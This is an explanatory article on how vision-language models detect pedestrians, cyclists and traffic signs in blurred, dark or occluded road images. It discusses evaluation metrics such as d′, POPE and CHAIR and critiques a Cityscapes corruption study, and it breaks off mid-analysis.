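# Recognition of pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs by vision-language models under blur, low light and occlusion

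## How a vision-language model reads a road image, and what blur, darkness and occlusion take away

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and relates them, usually by answering in text. It can describe a photograph of a street or answer a question about it, such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" General-purpose chatbots such as GPT-5 work this way, and engineers now also build VLMs into experimental driving systems that use a camera behind the windscreen. The camera shakes, works at night and often has its view partly blocked by other vehicles. How well the models still recognise pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs under these conditions depends partly on how they process the pixels before producing text, and on how much of the image each kind of degradation removes.

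### Why put a language model in a car

Driving software traditionally consists of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors accumulate from one module to the next. Newer systems map camera images directly to driving actions, but they still perform badly in rare situations, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Researchers hope that a vision-language model (VLM), with its broad training on images and text, can reason about scenes that no driving dataset contains. Some designs have the VLM produce the path, while others have it make only a high-level decision, such as yielding, and leave the path to a specialised driving module.

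The most visible recent example is *Alpamayo 2 Super*, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in August 2026. It joins a VLM of 32 billion parameters to a smaller network that plans paths. It also answers questions about road scenes, locates objects in the image and labels training data. A model of that size does not necessarily steer a car itself. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, the first Alpamayo models served as teachers, from which developers were to train smaller models for their own vehicles. The computers in vehicles limit how large a model can be, which is why Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) chose models below 4 billion parameters in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*.

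### From camera image to answer

Most open VLMs share one architecture, and the image passes through it in a fixed order.

The software first resizes the image. *Alpamayo R1 10B*, NVIDIA's model card for the first Alpamayo model, lists a camera resolution of 1080 × 1920 pixels and a network input of 320 × 576, which is three tenths of the original width and about 9% of the pixels. Some models shrink images less. Qwen3-VL, a widely used open VLM, accepts images of any shape and shrinks only those above a size limit. InternVL3.5 cuts a large image into tiles and processes them in parallel, which keeps more detail but takes more computation.

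The network then divides the image into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and over many layers mixes in information from the other patches. A projector converts these vectors into the input format of the language model, usually reducing their number to a quarter. Each remaining vector is a visual token, the counterpart of a word. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a version of Alpamayo whose encoder has 27 layers and represents each patch by 1,152 numbers. The projector merges four such vectors into one of 4,096 numbers, which a 36-layer language model then processes. The encoder holds only about 5% of the parameters.

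*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives an example in which an image of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so each token covers 784 pixels, a square of 28 × 28 or four patches of 14 × 14. The number of tokens grows with the resolution and the number of cameras, which creates a strong incentive to use fewer tokens per image. The same paper describes an encoder that processes seven cameras jointly and needs only about 41 tokens per image. Its driving metrics held up under this compression, but they measure the driven path, and a good average path is weak evidence that the tokens still represent a small, distant figure.

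Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next word. For a yes/no question, Theodoridis and colleagues take the most probable word as the answer. The model therefore gives an answer however little information the visual tokens contain, because the wording of the question and the statistics of typical streets are enough to make one word more probable than another. This influence is called the language prior, and it can produce a correct "yes" about a pedestrian who left no usable trace in the pixels.

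### Answers, rankings and boxes

Generative models write their answers word by word. Contrastive models, the best known of which are CLIP and SigLIP, turn the image into one vector and each candidate text into another, then compute how well the two match. An experimenter supplies a list of texts, such as "a pedestrian", "a bus" and "a traffic sign", and gets back a ranking. Cheng and Li (2026) tested both types in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, taking the top-ranked objects from the contrastive models and free text from the generative model Qwen2-VL.

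These outputs mean different things. In a ranking, "pedestrian" can drop out of the top five because "bus" moved up, even though the match between the image and "pedestrian" has not changed. If the experimenter always takes the top five classes and the street contains only three, at least two will be false alarms (objects reported but not in the scene), whatever the model computes. A written description has no fixed length, so it can leave out a pedestrian whom the same model would confirm when asked. The two families share parts. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses a SigLIP vision encoder, so a weakness in the encoder can affect both.

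A conventional object detector gives a more explicit output than a VLM. It lists rectangles in the image, each with a class and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.64". Engineers choose the score above which a box counts. Lowering this threshold reduces misses (objects that are present but unreported) and increases false alarms. Engineers can then check each box against the object's true position. A VLM's "yes" comes without a position, so it may be correct only because the model mistook a poster or a mannequin at the edge of the frame for a pedestrian. However, the probability of the word "yes" can serve as a score, and newer models such as Alpamayo 2 Super also output locations. Most tests of VLMs under blur and darkness still evaluate only the words.

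### How many pixels a pedestrian has

The size of an object in the image follows from the pinhole model of a camera:

w = f · W / D

W is the real width, D the distance, f the focal length in pixels and w the resulting width in pixels. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to calibrate a camera from a number plate of known size, and notes that f scales with image width.

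Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, is a good worked example because Cheng and Li drew their images from it. Its images are 2,048 pixels wide. A user quoted in Lightrun's *About depth*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, read a focal length of 2,262 pixels from the camera files. This figure is second-hand, but it is independently supported by Synscapes, a computer-generated dataset with a version for models designed around Cityscapes. Synscapes lists a focal length of 1,590.83 pixels for images 1,440 pixels wide, which scales to 2,262.5 pixels at a width of 2,048.

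A pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 40 m is therefore 2,262 × 0.5 / 40, or about 28, pixels wide in the image. If the pedestrian is 1.7 m tall, they are 96 pixels high. A traffic sign 0.6 m across at 50 m is about 27 pixels wide.

Alpamayo shrinks its own camera images to three tenths. If this sharp, daylight image is shrunk by the same factor, the pedestrian is 8.5 pixels wide and 29 high, and the sign is 8 pixels in each direction. With patches of 14 pixels, the pedestrian fills about 60% of the width of a patch and is two patches high. If the sign falls inside a single patch, it fills about a third of that patch's area, and only 8% of the area that one token represents. The model's reading of the sign then depends on a small share of one vector, or on even smaller shares of several if the sign spans more than one token.

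The lens matters as much as the resizing. The Cityscapes camera has a fairly narrow view. One automotive lens listed in the number-plate study has a 120-degree view and a focal length of 1,497 pixels at an image width of 2,880. With that lens, the same pedestrian would cover 19 pixels before any resizing, compared with 68 with a 30-degree lens.

### Blur

Experimenters mostly degrade clear images by computation, a method known as synthetic corruption. Each damaged image can be compared with a clear image of the same street at the same instant, so a changed answer to the same question points to the damage rather than a harder scene. Images recorded at night or in rain have no such matching clear image. However, synthetic damage is only as realistic as the formula used to produce it.

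For motion blur the formula is a convolution:

I′ = I ∗ K

I is the clean image, I′ is the blurred image, and K is a row of k entries, each equal to 1/k. Each pixel becomes the average of k neighbouring pixels on a horizontal line. Mammen and colleagues choose k at random between 15 and 34 pixels. Cheng and Li use three settings, the strongest of which is 25 pixels.

At k = 25, only the middle 4 columns of the 28-pixel-wide pedestrian keep their full contrast against an even background. The figure fades out over 24 columns on each side, so the smear is 52 pixels wide. Narrower parts lose more contrast. A leg 15 cm wide covers 8.5 pixels and keeps about a third of its contrast. A vertical stroke 5 cm wide on the sign covers 2.3 pixels and keeps about 9%, so the number on a speed limit sign disappears while a pale disc remains. Horizontal edges stay sharp, because the averaging runs along them.

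Reducing an image to three tenths of its width merges about three original pixels in a row into one. A 7-pixel blur then shrinks to about 2 pixels, and should remove little detail that resizing would not have removed anyway. The effect of a given kernel length also depends on the image width. A 25-pixel kernel spans 1.2% of the width of a Cityscapes image but more than 4% of one that is 576 pixels wide, so two experiments with the same kernel length may differ in relative blur by a factor of three or more.

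Most of a 25-pixel smear would have to come from the camera's movement. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m per second, 40 m away, moves through the image at 85 pixels per second. The Cityscapes camera took 17 frames per second, so an exposure can hardly have lasted longer than 59 milliseconds, in which time the pedestrian would move 5 pixels. A camera rotation of 0.63 degrees during the exposure is enough. For a 20-millisecond exposure, the car would have to turn at about 32 degrees per second, as on a tight corner in town. Such a turn smears the whole image almost evenly, and the formula describes it fairly well. Driving straight ahead instead stretches the image outwards from the point the car is moving towards, so nearby objects at the side smear far more than a distant pedestrian. Xie, Kong and colleagues, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving*, include this radial zoom blur as a separate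 corruption in their benchmark, DriveBench.

### Darkness

To darken an image, experimenters raise each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ (gamma) and add random noise n:

I′ = I^γ + n

The exponent hits dark pixels much harder than bright ones, as the values without noise show:

| Brightness in the clean image | γ = 1.6 | γ = 2.2 | γ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (a dark coat) | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
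| 0.25 (the wall behind it) | 0.109 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 0.80 (a white sign) | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.512 |

In an ordinary image file with 256 levels of brightness, the coat and the wall start 13 levels apart. At γ = 3.0 they are 2 levels apart, a difference that modest noise hides completely, while the sign is still at more than half of full brightness. Simulated darkness should therefore make models miss more pedestrians in dark clothes than signs.

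Some of this is reversible. Raising the result to the power 1/γ restores the original (the cube root of 0.008 is 0.2), but rounding and noise limit the recovery. At γ = 3.0, rounding to 256 levels turns the 32 darkest levels of the clean image black and merges levels 47 to 54 into one. The inverse also amplifies noise, about eightfold at the brightness of the coat. Xie and colleagues trained a restoration network on 600 street images, separately for each of six corruptions, including darkness and motion blur. Judging by sample pictures, they found that it mostly recovered the original, except after a corruption that reduces the number of colours. The test was easy because each network had trained on the same corruption it removed.

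A real night exposure differs from gamma darkening because much less light reaches the sensor. Suppose a pixel on the coat collects 10,000 photons by day. Photons arrive at random, and the count varies by roughly its square root, which here is 100, or 1%. With a thousandth of the light, the pixel collects about 10 photons, give or take 3. A pixel on the wall behind would collect 12 or 13, a difference too small to distinguish coat from wall reliably using single pixels. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the scatter along with the signal. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces the scatter but loses detail needed to recognise a distant pedestrian. Gamma darkening doesn't reproduce this scatter because it lowers the pixel values after the daytime exposure has collected its 10,000 photons. Xie and colleagues come closer to a real sensor by adding noise that imitates the random arrival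 of photons, as well as noise from the electronics.

Even perfectly simulated noise would not make a daytime image match one taken at night, because the light comes from different places after dark. Headlamps light up reflective signs and pedestrians' legs, and oncoming cars dazzle the camera. Exposures are also longer, which adds motion blur, whereas Cheng and Li apply each corruption separately. The exponents have no exact physical meaning either. Cordts, Omran and colleagues report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that they recorded 16 bits per colour value and compressed them to 8 bits with a logarithmic curve, so a value of 0.2 in such a file does not represent a fifth of the light. Anyone who wants dark images from this dataset still has to compute them, because the Cityscapes website lists only daytime recordings in good or medium weather.

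### Occlusion

The formula for occlusion uses a mask M, which is 1 where something blocks the view and 0 elsewhere:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + C ⊙ M

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and C is the content that fills the masked area. With C = 0 and a rectangular mask, the result is a black rectangle. Mammen and colleagues use two to four ellipses filled with a heavily blurred copy of the image, so that they resemble dirt or water on the lens.

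Blur and darkening leave some information in most patches, while a mask erases some patches entirely and leaves the rest intact. The effect of a mask on recognition therefore depends largely on where it lands. A rectangle over 8% of a Cityscapes image, the mildest of Cheng and Li's settings, could cover about sixty pedestrians of 28 by 96 pixels. It may cover the only pedestrian in the scene or just sky, and averages over many images hide this variation.

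Hiding a child behind a parked van tests a model differently from covering the child with a black rectangle. The rectangle is plainly foreign to the scene, so a model could in principle report that part of the view is missing, whereas an image with a parked van looks complete. The van also has a definite position in the scene. It hides only what is behind it, often leaves a head visible above the bonnet or feet under the chassis, and reveals more as the car moves forward, while a random rectangle covers parts of near and far objects alike. Unlike the position of a random rectangle, the van is also a clue that a child may be hidden, because children step out from between parked vehicles, and attentive drivers slow down beside them for that reason.

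The scoring also differs. Cheng and Li take the list of expected objects from the clean image. If the rectangle completely covers a pedestrian, failing to report that pedestrian counts as an omission, although no observer could do better except by guessing. If the van completely hides a child, however, the child occupies no pixels, so annotators have nothing to label and a model that reports an empty pavement gets full marks.

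## Yes/no questions and free descriptions as tests of recognition

Researchers can test whether a VLM recognizes a pedestrian by asking a yes/no question, such as "Is there a pedestrian visible in this image?", or by asking for a description of the scene and checking whether it mentions a pedestrian. Cheng and Li do both. A model can pass one test and fail the other on the same photograph, so results from blurred or darkened street images mean little unless the reader knows which test produced them.

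### What a "no" and a missing word mean

Yes/no questions about presence require the model to answer for every class. But when a model answers "no" about a cyclist who is in the picture, its visual tokens may still contain information about the cyclist. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) gives the example of a model that said there was no spoon in an image, although its attention maps, which show the parts of the image that weigh most in the answer, highlighted the spoon.

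A "yes" is harder to interpret because streets usually contain pedestrians and some models tend to answer yes whatever the question. If a test asks only about objects that are present, a program that always answers "yes" without using the image would get full marks, and the test would not reveal its false alarms.

A request for a description doesn't suggest any class to the model, but it also doesn't specify which objects to mention, so the description can omit a sign that the model recognized. Cheng and Li print a GPT-family model's outputs for a clear image of one intersection and nine degraded versions of it. Asked directly, the model confirmed a traffic sign in all ten images. Nine of its ten descriptions mention no sign, although most mention the traffic light. The tenth, written for the heaviest occlusion, mentions "signage". If only the descriptions were scored, the model would appear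 to have missed the sign in clear daylight and recognized it when a black rectangle covered a quarter of the image.

Scoring descriptions introduces its own errors. Cheng and Li search the text for keywords. A search for "traffic sign" misses "signage", and a search for "pedestrian" misses "a woman with a pram". The search for "pedestrian" also matches "no pedestrians are visible", so the model gets credit for recognising a pedestrian it said was not there.

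### Hits, false alarms and the yes bias

Suppose an experimenter asks about pedestrians on some images that contain one and some that do not. Two rates summarise the answers:

H = "yes" answers on images with a pedestrian / all images with a pedestrian

F = "yes" answers on images without a pedestrian / all images without a pedestrian

H is the hit rate, and 1 − H is the miss rate. F is the false-alarm rate. A model can raise H simply by answering yes more often, but F then rises too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates this habit from the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. In the version that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, each image gives the observer some amount of evidence, and the observer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two quantities follow from the rates:

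d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence with and without a pedestrian, assuming both follow bell curves of equal width. The response criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means a bias toward answering yes.

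The table shows how much this matters for three hypothetical models. Its last two columns give the share of correct answers when 50% of the images contain a pedestrian and when 90% do.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c | Correct, half with pedestrian | Correct, 90% with pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 | 79% | 71.8% |
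| C | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 | 50% | 86% |

B misses six times as many pedestrians as A but discriminates better. C answers yes in 95% of cases whether or not a pedestrian is present, so its answers contain no information about the image. Yet on a set in which nine images out of ten contain a pedestrian, C is 14 points more accurate than B. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a VLM that judges damaged buildings, similarly warns that where unsafe buildings are common, a model can become more accurate by calling buildings unsafe more readily, without discriminating any better.

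An engineer might still prefer A, since a missed pedestrian is worse than needless braking. But an engineer who can read the probability of the word "yes" can lower B's threshold until B also reaches 95% hits. Under the same bell-curve assumption, B would then give about 48% false alarms, compared with A's 60%.

The two quantities also separate changes in a model's caution from changes in its ability to discriminate when images are bad. Say a model has 90% hits and 20% false alarms on clear streets, which gives a d′ of 2.12. If darkness lowers the rates to 75% and 7%, d′ is 2.15, so the model has become more cautious but discriminates about as well as before. If darkness leaves hits at 90% but raises false alarms to 50%, d′ drops to 1.28. This is more worrying because the model may be relying on its language prior where visual evidence is missing, and an experimenter who counts only misses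 would report that darkness had no effect.

At a hit rate of exactly 100%, z is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies d′ to questions about whether two photographs show the same animal, replaces the hit rate for x hits out of n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). With this correction, a perfect score gives a z of 2.3 on 50 images and 3.1 on 500, so a very high d′ partly reflects the number of images.

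The criterion also depends on the wording. In tests of language models without images, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion c by 0.78 on average and sensitivity d′ by only 0.16. If VLMs behave similarly, two experiments that phrase the pedestrian question differently can produce different miss rates even when the model's d′ is the same in both.

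### Hallucination rate and critical omission rate

Cheng and Li define two measures that researchers can apply to descriptions. For each image, they divide the number of named classes that are absent by the number of all named classes, and then average over N images:

HR = (1/N) · Σ |named but absent| / |named|

This is the hallucination rate (HR). It differs from F because its denominator is the number of objects the model named, so an HR of 10% does not show how often the model reports a pedestrian on an empty street. Cheng and Li add a tiny constant to the denominator, so a description that names nothing scores zero and keeps the rate low. The average also gives short descriptions as much weight as long ones. If one description names a single object, wrongly, and another names nine, all correctly, HR is 50%, although only one of the ten mentions is false.

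The critical omission rate (COR) is the share of images in which at least one safety-critical class is present and the output leaves it out:

COR = (1/N) · Σ I(some critical class present but not named)

I is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts the same whether the model left out one class or all of them, so COR can be higher than the omission rate for any single class. If every image contains a pedestrian, a cyclist and a traffic sign, and a model names each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it names all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. COR is then 27%, although the model misses each class only 10% of the time. COR would be 10% if the model always missed all three classes in the same images, and 30% if it never missed more than one class in an image.

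A very high COR therefore sounds worse than it is. If every image contained three classes, a model that named each class 65% of the time would get the 72% that Qwen2-VL scores on clear Cityscapes images. That is still poor, but it does not mean the model overlooks seven pedestrians in ten. COR also does not penalize a yes bias, so a model that answers yes to every presence question gets a perfect zero. Cheng and Li compute COR from both descriptions and presence answers but publish one figure per condition, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from objects the model denied and how much from objects it left unmentioned.

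### POPE, and what faulty labels do to it

Most of what researchers know about the two forms of question comes from ordinary photographs. The standard set of presence questions is POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its most common version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 object classes. It asks six questions about each photograph, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. In the random variant, the absent objects can come from any of the 80 classes. The popular variant uses the most frequent classes, and the adversarial variant uses the classes that most often appear with the objects in the picture, such as skis in a scene with a snowboard.

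POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and the hit rate. A model that always answers yes scores 67%.

Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every label. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable, while 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. Some of these errors are directly relevant to road scenes. The original annotators had overlooked people in the background and behind glass, so a model that found them was marked as giving a false alarm. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models, and PaliGemma2-3B rose from fourteenth to fourth.

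The published counts for the adversarial questions are enough to work out d′, and it does not settle the matter either:

| Model | Labels | Hits | False alarms | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | original | 95.9% | 33.7% | 83.5% | 2.16 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | original | 79.7% | 4.3% | 86.6% | 2.55 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | corrected | 99.7% | 31.0% | 83.5% | 3.30 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | corrected | 89.7% | 3.8% | 92.2% | 3.04 |

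PaliGemma has the better F1 under both sets of labels, but correcting the labels reverses the two models' order by d′. The InternVL model had 61 misses under the original labels and 3 under the corrected ones. Four more misses among 1,187 questions would reverse the order again. When scores are near 100%, a few labels decide the comparison, which is a good reason to publish the counts along with any summary score.

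POPE has also become too easy. *DASH* (2025) calls it saturated because so many of the remaining false alarms are label errors, and *To See or To Please* (2026) reports more than 85% accuracy for seven of nine models. Models still differ on the adversarial questions, however. Qwen2.5-VL's share of yes answers was 12.5 percentage points higher on them than on the random ones, compared with 4 points for Phi-3.5-Vision. If the questions about present objects were the same in both sets, as they are in the full benchmark, the whole increase came from the half about absent objects, and Qwen2.5-VL's false-alarm rate rose by about 25 points. On a street, almost every question about an absent pedestrian is adversarial, because pedestrians usually appear with the pavements, crossings and parked cars that are already in the image.

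Even converting the model's output into "yes" or "no" can introduce errors. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the scores of two vocabulary entries, one for "yes" and one for "no". LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, never produced either entry in 9,000 answers. It always used the capitalised forms with a space in front, which are separate entries. The shortcut turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers on the adversarial questions into "yes". This raised its hit rate from 78% to 96% and its false alarm rate from 12% to 56%, and lowered its d′ from 1.95 to 1.58. The shortcut therefore made a model that leans slightly towards "no" appear strongly biased towards "yes".

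Searching the written answer for the first "yes" or "no" gave the right result for most models in the audit. For InstructBLIP, however, the program counted every answer as a yes because the text it searched did not begin with the answer.

### Scoring descriptions

The oldest widely used measure for descriptions is CHAIR, from 2018. It searches a caption for the 80 COCO classes and a list of synonyms. In the form that *SDCD* (2026) uses, it divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of all objects mentioned. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair, because "seat" is on the synonym list. They also note that a model gets a perfect score if it names one object correctly in the whole test and otherwise writes "a natural scene".

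Kaul and colleagues' alternative, THRONE, uses three other language models to classify whether the description implies that a given object is in the image. Each model gets the question in three wordings, and a verdict counts only if all nine answers agree. Based on a check against human judgement, Kaul and colleagues estimate that 96% of the hallucinations THRONE flags are real, compared with 91% for CHAIR. They also measure recall, the share of present objects that the description names, so a model can no longer score well by writing very little.

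Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, found a problem with both methods. A caption can name an object without asserting that it is there, as in "a bench for people to sit on", "possibly a remote control" or "no cars are visible". They collected captions from five models and used GPT-4o to classify the mentions. CHAIR and THRONE each counted about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. THRONE flagged at most 14% of plain denials for any model, but did worse on hedges and pictures of objects. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR flagged 49% of the non-assertive mentions and caught only 68% of the real hallucinations.

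How non-assertive mentions are scored matters more as models improve. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated 28.2% of the objects it asserted, and 1.3% of its mentions were non-assertive. The four newer models hallucinated between 5.7% and 8.9% of the objects they asserted, and between 4.2% and 5.0% of their mentions were non-assertive. Hedges may well be more common on dark or blurred images, where "There may be a person near the kerb" can be a sensible description. A scorer has to decide in advance whether such a sentence counts as a hit.

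### Whether the two forms agree

Kaul and colleagues tested the same 11 models with both yes/no questions and free descriptions. The ranking by descriptions and the ranking by POPE had a correlation of 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation rose to 0.4 when they asked every model about all 80 classes on every image. With only 11 models, a rough 95% interval around 0.2 runs from −0.45 to 0.7. The rankings therefore differ, but there are too few models to tell whether they are moderately related or unrelated.

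Two versions of LLaVA show what such a disagreement looks like:

| Model | Precision, POPE | Hits, POPE | Precision, descriptions | Recall, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3 | 58.0% | 98.4% | 79.9% | 65.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 81.9% | 90.8% | 69.9% | 56.4% |

With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the first row implies a false-alarm rate of about 71% and a d′ of 1.6, and the second implies 20% and 2.2. The newer version is clearly better on presence questions, but its descriptions are worse on both measures. LLaVA-v1.3 answered yes to almost every presence question, and its free descriptions left out a third of the objects present.

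Kaul and colleagues conclude from the exhaustive questions that POPE badly underestimates hallucination, because LLaVA-v1.3's precision falls from 58.0% to 7.7%. But precision also falls when the experimenter asks about more absent objects, even if the model behaves the same. If three of the 80 classes are present in an image, a model that keeps a hit rate of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 71% gives about 3 right and 55 wrong yes answers, a precision of 5%. The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) don't depend on the number of absent objects, as long as those objects are equally hard, so they are better for comparing experiments.

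Later studies looked at single objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) took the objects from LLaVA's own descriptions and asked the same model whether each was in the image. The model answered "no" for about 10% of them. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked by hand whether the description or the yes/no answer was right in such cases. For questions about the existence of objects, 94% of LLaVA-1.5's "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers were correct.

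These figures are hard to reconcile with the 28.2% that Hsu and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5. If the model denies 10% of what it has named, and the short answers are as reliable as Han and colleagues found, only about 12% of the named objects can be hallucinations. However, the images and labels differ between the studies, and the manual check covered only 100 questions per model, some of them about colours and positions. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is still uncertain.

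A larger gap for road safety is that both studies started from objects the model had mentioned, so they could detect invented objects but not omissions, such as a pedestrian left out of the description. The best evidence on omissions is indirect. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-v1.5 to list present and absent objects before writing its description. Recall in descriptions rose from 56.4% to 77.0%, while F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 86.7%. Evidently, the original model could already recognize many of the objects that its descriptions omitted.

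Driving images have had less attention. In *AutoTrust*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked six models closed and open questions about road scenes. The broad ranking was the same for both types of question, with the general-purpose models GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6 ahead of the four models built for driving. Hua and colleagues also report that the models did better on open questions, but the two types are scored on different scales. The closed score is the share of correct answers. For the open score, GPT-4o rates the model's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the model's rating is divided by the reference's. A fluent answer that overlooks a cyclist can still get a 7 when the reference gets a 9, for a score of 78%. The tests of night, rain and fog used only closed questions.

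### What a fair paired test on road images needs

The model should receive the yes/no question and the request for a description in separate conversations about the same image, because otherwise it could copy the answer from its own description. The wording of both prompts has to stay the same from the clear image to the most degraded one. A third prompt, "List every road user and traffic sign you can see," would help. If a sign is missing from the description but appears in the list, the model had recognised it and left it out.

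A fair test also needs images of streets where pedestrians would be expected but are absent. These should come from the same camera as the images with pedestrians, be degraded in the same way, and be paired with questions at every severity level. One way to obtain them is to erase the pedestrian from a copy of the image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) similarly removed parts of familiar objects, and the ten models it tested often reported the removed part as visible or said that something was hiding it. A bare signpost would be a good equivalent for traffic signs. Because erasing can leave traces in the pixels, at least part of the set should show streets that had no pedestrians when photographed.

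Annotators then have to check the labels, particularly for small figures in the background. They need rules for doubtful cases, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is a cyclist and whether the back of a sign counts as a sign. For occlusion, they also have to record how much of each object remains visible and put pedestrians whom the mask covers completely in a separate group.

With both answers in hand, each object that is present falls into one of four cells:

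| | Named in the description | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | consistent recognition | left out, or a guessed "yes" |
| Answer "no" | contradiction | missed in both forms |

The upper right cell is ambiguous, and questions about absent objects help to interpret it. Suppose a model confirms 90 of 100 signs and names 60 of those 90 in its descriptions, leaving 30 confirmed but unnamed. If it also reports a sign in 5% of comparable scenes without one, it probably recognised most of the 30 and left them out. If it does so in 80%, its confirmations are very weak evidence of recognition. Asking the same questions without the image (a text-only control) shows how well the model can do from the wording alone.

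The scorer for free descriptions should count "commuters" and "a child on the kerb" as mentions of pedestrians but not "no pedestrians are visible", and a person should check a sample of its decisions. Experimenters should publish the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each class and severity level.

The number of test images also matters. A hit rate of 90% measured on 50 images has a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%, too wide to show a modest effect of blur. With synthetic corruption, a small set can reveal more if the experimenter counts the answers that change between the clean and corrupted versions of each image. If blur changes eight of fifty answers from yes to no and one from no to yes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

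## The Cityscapes experiment with graded blur, darkness and occlusion

In a January 2026 study, Cheng and Li tested three VLMs on street images damaged by blur, darkness or occlusion, each at three strengths. They conclude that moderate damage causes severe failures, in which models invent objects, miss pedestrians and signs, and misjudge whether it is safe to keep driving. Their tables support a much weaker conclusion, mainly because the failures are nearly as common on the undamaged images.

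### The design

The models receive three prompts for every image. One requests a description of the scene. The presence prompt requires "true" or "false" for each of eight classes: car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic light and traffic sign. There is no cyclist class, and a parked bicycle is enough to make "bicycle" true. The safety prompt requires a decision and a reason, such as "NO" because pedestrians are crossing in front of the car.

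Qwen2-VL answers these prompts in words, while CLIP and SigLIP only rank candidate texts. Each image comes in a clean version and nine degraded ones:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur (length of the kernel) | 7 pixels | 15 pixels | 25 pixels |
| Darkness (γ, with added noise) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Occlusion (share of the image covered) | 8% | 15% | 25% |

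The experiment also includes three conventional segmentation networks, run on the same images to compare their drop in performance with that of the VLMs.

### Omission is high before any damage

The critical omission rate, the share of images in which the output leaves out at least one safety-critical class, comes out as follows:

| Condition | CLIP | SigLIP | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 92% | 72% |
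| Darkness 1 | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| Darkness 2 | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| Darkness 3 | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Blur 1 | 98% | 92% | 68% |
| Blur 2 | 100% | 86% | 76% |
| Blur 3 | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Occlusion 1 | 80% | 88% | 74% |
| Occlusion 2 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Occlusion 3 | 84% | 78% | 78% |

CLIP omits a critical class in 94% of clear daylight images and SigLIP in 92%, so blur could raise their rates by at most 6 and 8 points. Qwen2-VL starts lower, and its rate rises with blur, from 68% to 76% to 86%. In medium darkness, however, it omits a critical class less often than on clear images.

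Omission does not rise at every step from the clean image through the three severity levels for any model under any corruption. It should if it depended on severity in the way Cheng and Li suggest. For SigLIP, omission falls at every step in both darkness and occlusion. Of the 27 degraded results, 14 are lower than the same model's clean result and nine are higher.

Cityscapes partly explains why omission is so high on clean images. *CAR* (2021), which adds attributes to the dataset's labels, reports 20,868 traffic signs, 17,994 persons and only 1,807 riders. The counts appear to cover the 2,975 training images, which would average about seven signs and six persons per image. Cordts and colleagues also define the sign class broadly, to include parking signs, direction signs and reflector posts. If Cheng and Li took their list of expected classes from these labels, they would count a sensible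 description of a crossroads as a critical omission for leaving out the reflector posts.

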